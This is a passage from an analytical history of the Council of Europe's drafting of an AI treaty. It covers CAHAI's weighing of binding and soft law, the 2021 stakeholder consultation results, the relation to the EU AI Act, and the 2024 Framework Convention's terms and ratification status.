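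A new treaty could cover everything at once, as either an ordinary convention or a framework convention. The two are equally binding on states but differ in how much they spell out. For example, an ordinary convention could set out a right to an explanation of an automated decision, and the matching duties, in some detail. A framework convention would typically oblige the state to work towards providing explanations, and individuals could not rely on this obligation until the state had passed its own law.

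An ordinary convention would give stronger protection and set the same rules across borders, which should also help companies that sell in several countries. CAHAI worried, however, that detailed duties might be premature. States could refuse to sign, and if they did accept rigid rules, those rules could hold back useful research. A framework convention would be easier to accept, and states could add more detailed protocols later, as they had done with the ban on human cloning under the Oviedo Convention. But each protocol needs its own ratifications, and many protocols could make the law harder to follow.

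Another drawback of any treaty is that a state can vote for it, sign it and never ratify it. CAHAI could not say whether negotiation and entry into force would take months or years. The Council of Europe's 2018 update to its data protection treaty was still not in force, which gave some grounds for caution. But 64 states had joined its cybercrime convention, well over the organisation's membership.

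Soft law avoids most of these delays. Governments can adopt a recommendation quickly and revise it when the technology changes, and companies can build it into their purchasing and auditing. CAHAI objected that nobody can enforce it. The European Convention requires states to protect people's rights, and they cannot rely on voluntary codes to meet that duty. CAHAI also considered practical measures that could support any of the other options, such as a European benchmarking institute and a standard model for impact assessments.

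### Why the group preferred a combination

In October, some members argued that soft law was useful because it guides national lawmakers and can prepare the way for binding domestic rules. Meneceur had made much the same case in 2018. Other members wanted an "umbrella" convention because existing treaties covered only parts of the subject and countries outside Europe could also join a Council of Europe convention.

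The group agreed on a binding convention or framework convention, supplemented by soft law for particular fields. The treaty would contain the principles meant to last, and governments could revise the guidance for each field without reopening the treaty. Mantelero had already recommended this combination, and members had supported it at their first meeting in September.

They found it harder to agree on how openly the study should favour a treaty, which was the subject of the October dispute over its introduction. The best reason for staying neutral is that the decision belonged to the ministers, and a sceptical government would have little reason to trust a feasibility study that gave its conclusion on the first page. The case for clear guidance was that governments wanted it and the legal group needed to know roughly what it would be drafting. Claudia Luciani, a Council of Europe director,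 told the meeting that member states expected concrete indications, including on a possible binding instrument.

Senior staff were fairly open about their preference for a binding instrument. At a Bureau meeting on 23 November, Jan Kleijssen cited a resolution of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly in favour of one, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report* (2020). He took it as a clear sign of what national governments wanted, but the Assembly's members are national parliamentarians, so their vote was better evidence of support in parliaments than in governments. Teves told the same meeting that the policy group considered a legally binding instrument the most appropriate way forward. The Bureau welcomed guidance from the group but warned against pre-empting the plenary.

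The final feasibility study was a compromise between the two sides. Its introduction calls only for a "legal response", without the word "binding". It concludes that a suitable framework will "likely" combine binding and non-binding instruments, and invites the ministers to have CAHAI work out the details, which "could" include a binding instrument. This wording is softer than what Teves had told the Bureau, but a treaty remained central to the plan.

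CAHAI left open whether the treaty should be a convention or a framework convention. It wanted fairly specific provisions that were not "overly prescriptive", and these aims are in tension. If most of the detail went into soft law, the combination of binding and soft law would have the same weakness CAHAI had found in ethics guidelines.

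## The 2021 consultation and the path to a convention

CAHAI put off its consultation until after the feasibility study, then held it from 30 March to 9 May 2021. Most of the 260 replies favoured binding rules. By then the Legal Frameworks Group was already drafting treaty provisions, and the ministers backed that direction on 21 May, before the secretariat had finished analysing the replies. The consultation therefore influenced what a treaty might contain more than whether to write one.

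### Planning the consultation

The Consultations and Outreach Group originally had bigger plans. The Council of Europe's *Draft Progress Report* (2020) mentions more than 220 stakeholders whom member states wanted to consult and more than 40 possible ways of consulting them. Members hoped to reach marginalised groups and people who are affected by AI but have no particular interest in it. Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer who represented non-governmental organisations in the group, coordinated the list of stakeholders.

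CAHAI settled for a single online questionnaire, because the Bureau thought one method would produce comparable answers in the time available. According to the Council of Europe's *Plan d'action pour la consultation multipartite* (2021), the questionnaire had 50 questions and took 60 to 75 minutes. It was in English and French, and governments could translate it or hold national consultations. Private individuals could not take part. Each respondent had to name an institution, such as a ministry, company, university or charity.

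This design suited organisations with legal staff. A tenants' group whose members had lost benefits because of a faulty program could have replied, but it would have needed someone with a spare hour who was familiar enough with regulatory sandboxes to have a view on them. According to the plan, the consultation was also meant to help the legal group prepare the main elements of a binding instrument, so the organisers had largely assumed an answer to the main question.

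The secretariat prepared the action plan, which is dated 23 February 2021, twelve days after the last meeting at which Meneceur is listed. He is not listed for the June meeting that reviewed the results. Neither document names a drafter. Judging by the dates, any part he had in the consultation was probably in the planning.

### Who replied

Of the 260 replies, 234 came from Europe, 17 from North America, seven from Asia and one each from South America and Africa. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 49 respondents as state-based. Civil society supplied 31 per cent of the replies, government and public administration 28 per cent, universities 20 per cent and business 19 per cent. The European Commission sent a letter describing its own proposed regulation instead of filling in the questionnaire.

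These respondents chose to take part, so the percentages can't be used to estimate what Europeans, or even European institutions, thought. A national ministry's response also counted the same as a small charity's. The mix of respondents matters most where the groups disagreed. For example, if 64 of the 80 civil society respondents and 72 of the 180 others wanted a certain ban, support would be 136 out of 260, or 52 per cent. If only half as many civil society groups had replied, with the same split of opinion, support would have been 104 out of 220, or 47 per cent, which is no longer a majority.

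Lopsided results are more reliable. Only 16 respondents agreed that self-regulation by companies was enough to prevent violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. About 50 replies came from business, so at least two thirds of the business respondents did not agree, and no plausible change in the mix of respondents would reverse the result. CAHAI published the replies in full, and they were also useful as a collection of arguments from named organisations.

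### What the respondents wanted

Of the respondents, 48.5 per cent preferred a simple, technologically neutral definition of AI, 16.5 per cent wanted no definition, and 13.5 per cent wanted one based on automated decision-making. Only 4.6 per cent chose a definition based on machine learning. The first group was slightly less than half, although the draft analysis calls it a "vast majority".

Respondents then said how governments should treat systems that posed different risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The table gives their answers as percentages and leaves out those who had no opinion or gave another answer.

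| Type of risk | Binding law | Ban | Moratorium | Self-regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe and likely | 51.9 | 28.8 | 10.8 | 5.4 |
| Severe but unlikely | 61.2 | 6.9 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Minor but likely | 57.7 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 28.5 |

The secretariat concluded that respondents wanted binding regulation "regardless of the level of risk". But the questionnaire left out risks that were both minor and unlikely. When the secretariat explained the omission, it acknowledged that self-regulation would have been most popular for those risks.

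About 76 per cent of respondents rejected the claim that self-regulation works better than government regulation, and 85 per cent rejected the claim that it is sufficient. When asked whether existing legal instruments, binding or not, were enough, 74 per cent disagreed. In its conclusions, the secretariat mistakenly presented the 74 per cent figure as the level of support for a new binding instrument. A respondent could find existing instruments inadequate and want better guidelines or stricter national law instead. None of the 50 questions was directly about whether the Council of Europe should adopt a treaty.

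The replies are still good evidence of support for binding rules of some kind. 78.5 per cent of respondents wanted human rights impact assessments to be part of a binding instrument, and 69 per cent said the same of audits. Respondents were much more divided on sandboxes, which 40 per cent wanted in a binding text and 38 per cent in a non-binding one. Asked to name up to three sectors that needed a binding instrument, 163 respondents chose justice and 158 chose law enforcement.

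Facial recognition was the most divisive subject. Of the respondents, 53 per cent supported a ban on its use in public spaces, 25 per cent opposed one, and 22 per cent were indifferent or had no opinion. In their comments, civil society groups used the word "surveillance" almost 200 times, businesses about ten times and the public sector just under 20 times. The narrow majority for a ban could easily have depended on who replied. A weaker safeguard had much more support, with 82 per cent wanting a person to check a facial recognition result before it was used in a way that affected someone's freedom.

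Social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour, was less controversial. Respondents could pick up to five types of system that posed the greatest risk, and 166 picked the scoring of individuals, more than picked any other type. Seventy-eight per cent agreed that public institutions should avoid using AI to promote or discredit a way of life or opinion, and about 10 per cent disagreed.

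Respondents were less willing to accept a general ban, even on systems proven to violate human rights: 55 per cent wanted one, while 34 per cent chose "other". One government suggested banning systems designed for an unlawful purpose, such as social scoring, and giving developers a chance to repair the rest, with increasing penalties if they failed. This distinction is sensible because a hiring program that turns out to discriminate may be repairable, whereas a program designed to identify peaceful protesters is harmful even when it works as intended.

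### Drafting before the results

At its February meeting, the legal group agreed to write treaty provisions that the ministers could adapt to soft law, and some delegations asked for a traditional convention. According to the Council of Europe, delegates argued that many non-binding instruments for particular sectors already existed but worked less well in practice. The group asked its seven sub-groups for first drafts by mid-March, two weeks before the consultation opened.

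On 31 May and 1 June the group examined a set of model provisions based on the work of the first five sub-groups. The Council of Europe called this document "a mock-up" of a possible legal instrument. The other two sub-groups, listed in February as those on liability and red lines, still had to contribute. The analysis of the consultation is dated 17 June, after the first version of the draft was written but while it could still be changed.

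The ministers met on 21 May, twelve days after the questionnaire closed. Gregor Strojin, CAHAI's chair, told the June meeting that they had reaffirmed the aim of a binding instrument with broad principles, supplemented where necessary by texts for particular sectors, while "keeping an open mind". The policy group had preferred this combination in 2020.

CAHAI adopted its final proposals at an online plenary from 30 November to 2 December 2021. In the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), it went further than in the feasibility study and told the ministers that the framework should be a binding instrument. It recommended classifying AI systems by risk and giving people affected by public-sector decisions a right, with exceptions, to human review. It also favoured combining direct rights for individuals with duties for states, so that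 countries would apply the treaty more uniformly. CAHAI said detailed guidance on impact assessment could stay outside the treaty.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission had published its proposal for an AI regulation three weeks into the consultation. Claudia Luciani, the Council of Europe director, told the June meeting that the two projects were complementary, as Kleijssen had argued in May.

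The AI Act, which the EU adopted in June 2024, lists prohibited practices and provides for fines on companies that sell or use AI in the EU. The treaty, by contrast, binds only states and the EU, so a company cannot breach it.

The convention and the AI Act overlap much more in subject matter than Luciani and Kleijssen suggested. Both deal with discrimination, transparency and human oversight, and both adjust duties to risk. When the EU ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the principles to private companies through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. The convention therefore probably adds little to companies' existing duties inside the EU. It could add more in Norway, Japan or the United Kingdom, where the Act does not generally apply to a company's domestic business.

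The EU had an interest in this wider reach. Eunews reported that when the EU signed the convention, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen celebrated the AI Act going "global". That was an overstatement, because signing the convention does not mean agreeing to the Act's product rules, prohibitions or fines.

### From CAHAI's proposals to the convention

CAI took over in 2022 with a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument based on general common principles, which other instruments could supplement in particular sectors. Its negotiators came from the 46 remaining member states (Russia had left the organisation that March), the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Israel and Japan, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. On 17 May 2024 the Committee of Ministers adopted the result as a framework convention,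 a form CAHAI had left undecided.

Because of the convention's form, most of its articles require each party to "adopt or maintain" measures, for example to protect equality or privacy. It also leaves out most of the direct rights that CAHAI had favoured, including the mandatory right to human review.

In 2021 CAHAI asked for a definition of AI that was legally precise, likely to last and compatible with other instruments. The treaty's negotiators took theirs from the OECD. It covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. This is clearer than the 2020 study's broad definition and makes it easier for companies to work across borders. But a benefits calculator that only applies rules written by an official probably does not "infer" anything, so the treaty may not help a family that loses its housing benefit because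 of such a program.

In its analysis of the consultation, the secretariat called for a well-defined list of prohibited applications that would leave no room for interpretation. CAHAI instead proposed that the treaty allow for bans or moratoriums, and only where no other equally effective measure was available. It singled out some biometric systems and social scoring. The convention names neither, but requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government that wants to scan the faces of demonstrators can therefore assess the practice itself and decide not to ban it. The AI Act is stricter on this point, since it prohibits certain kinds of social scoring outright and allows police to use live facial recognition in public only in listed situations.

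CAHAI wanted the same principles to apply to public and private organisations. Under the convention, they apply fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each party chooses whether to apply the convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures" to address the risks. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the principles to companies and Ukraine chose other measures.

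**National security.** The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence, but CAHAI left open how to treat national security. Respondents had ranked it joint third among the areas where AI posed the highest risk, but it was not among the sectors they could choose from when asked where a binding instrument was needed. Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international human rights law.

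### Objections and replies

Fanucci, who had coordinated the list of stakeholders in 2020, criticised the treaty when it opened for signature in September 2024. She told Reuters that its principles were so broad and had so many caveats that she doubted anyone could enforce them effectively. She also objected to the national security exemption and the lighter treatment of private companies. The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, had warned that March that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently.

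In the convention's explanatory report, the negotiators responded to the objection about private companies by stating that a party that chooses "other appropriate measures" must have real measures in place to deal with the risks, not simply acknowledge them. This only partly meets the objection, because those measures can include voluntary ones, which brings back the self-regulation that 85 per cent of the consultation's respondents had considered insufficient.

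The case for the national security exemption is somewhat better. Members of the Council of Europe remain bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, and an intelligence service that uses AI to spy on journalists can still violate it. But the European Convention does not bind the United States, Canada or Japan. Even in Europe, the exemption removes duties that would apply before any harm occurs, and existing law mostly lacked such duties.

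A more general defence is that stricter terms would have kept important countries out. CAHAI had wanted non-European states to be able to join, partly because AI companies work across borders. The United States signed on the first day, and might well not have signed if the treaty had imposed the same duties on all American companies. But it has not ratified the treaty, and if it never does, Europe will have accepted weaker rules for very little in return.

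### Signatures, ratifications and CDNET

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention* lists ten first-day signatories. Albania became the twenty-first signatory in June 2026. Fifteen of the 21 are Council of Europe member states, five are other countries (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), and one is the EU. None of the EU's 27 member states has signed separately. Among the Council of Europe's 19 members outside the EU, only Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Turkey have not signed.

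Ratification has been much slower. The EU ratified on 15 May 2026, and in October the Treaty Database still listed no other ratification. The convention needs five, including three by Council of Europe member states, and the EU's does not count towards those three. It would then enter into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, so even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

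Two years is not unusually long for a treaty that may require new national laws, so the delay does not show that governments have lost interest. But the delay weakens one argument for a binding instrument, because the convention does not yet bind anyone, while guidelines adopted in 2021 could have been in use for five years.

A new committee, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), will act as the convention's custodian until the treaty enters into force and the parties have their own conference, according to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*. CDNET began work on 1 January 2026, and its current mandate runs to the end of 2027. It also coordinates the Council of Europe's work on new technologies and advises the ministers.

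CDNET first met in Strasbourg on 16–17 April 2026. Members elected Mario Hernández Ramos as chair and Thomas Schneider as vice-chair (Council of Europe, *CDNET holds its first plenary meeting in Strasbourg*, 2026). Both had attended the legal group's first meeting in February 2021, Hernández Ramos for Spain and Schneider for Switzerland.
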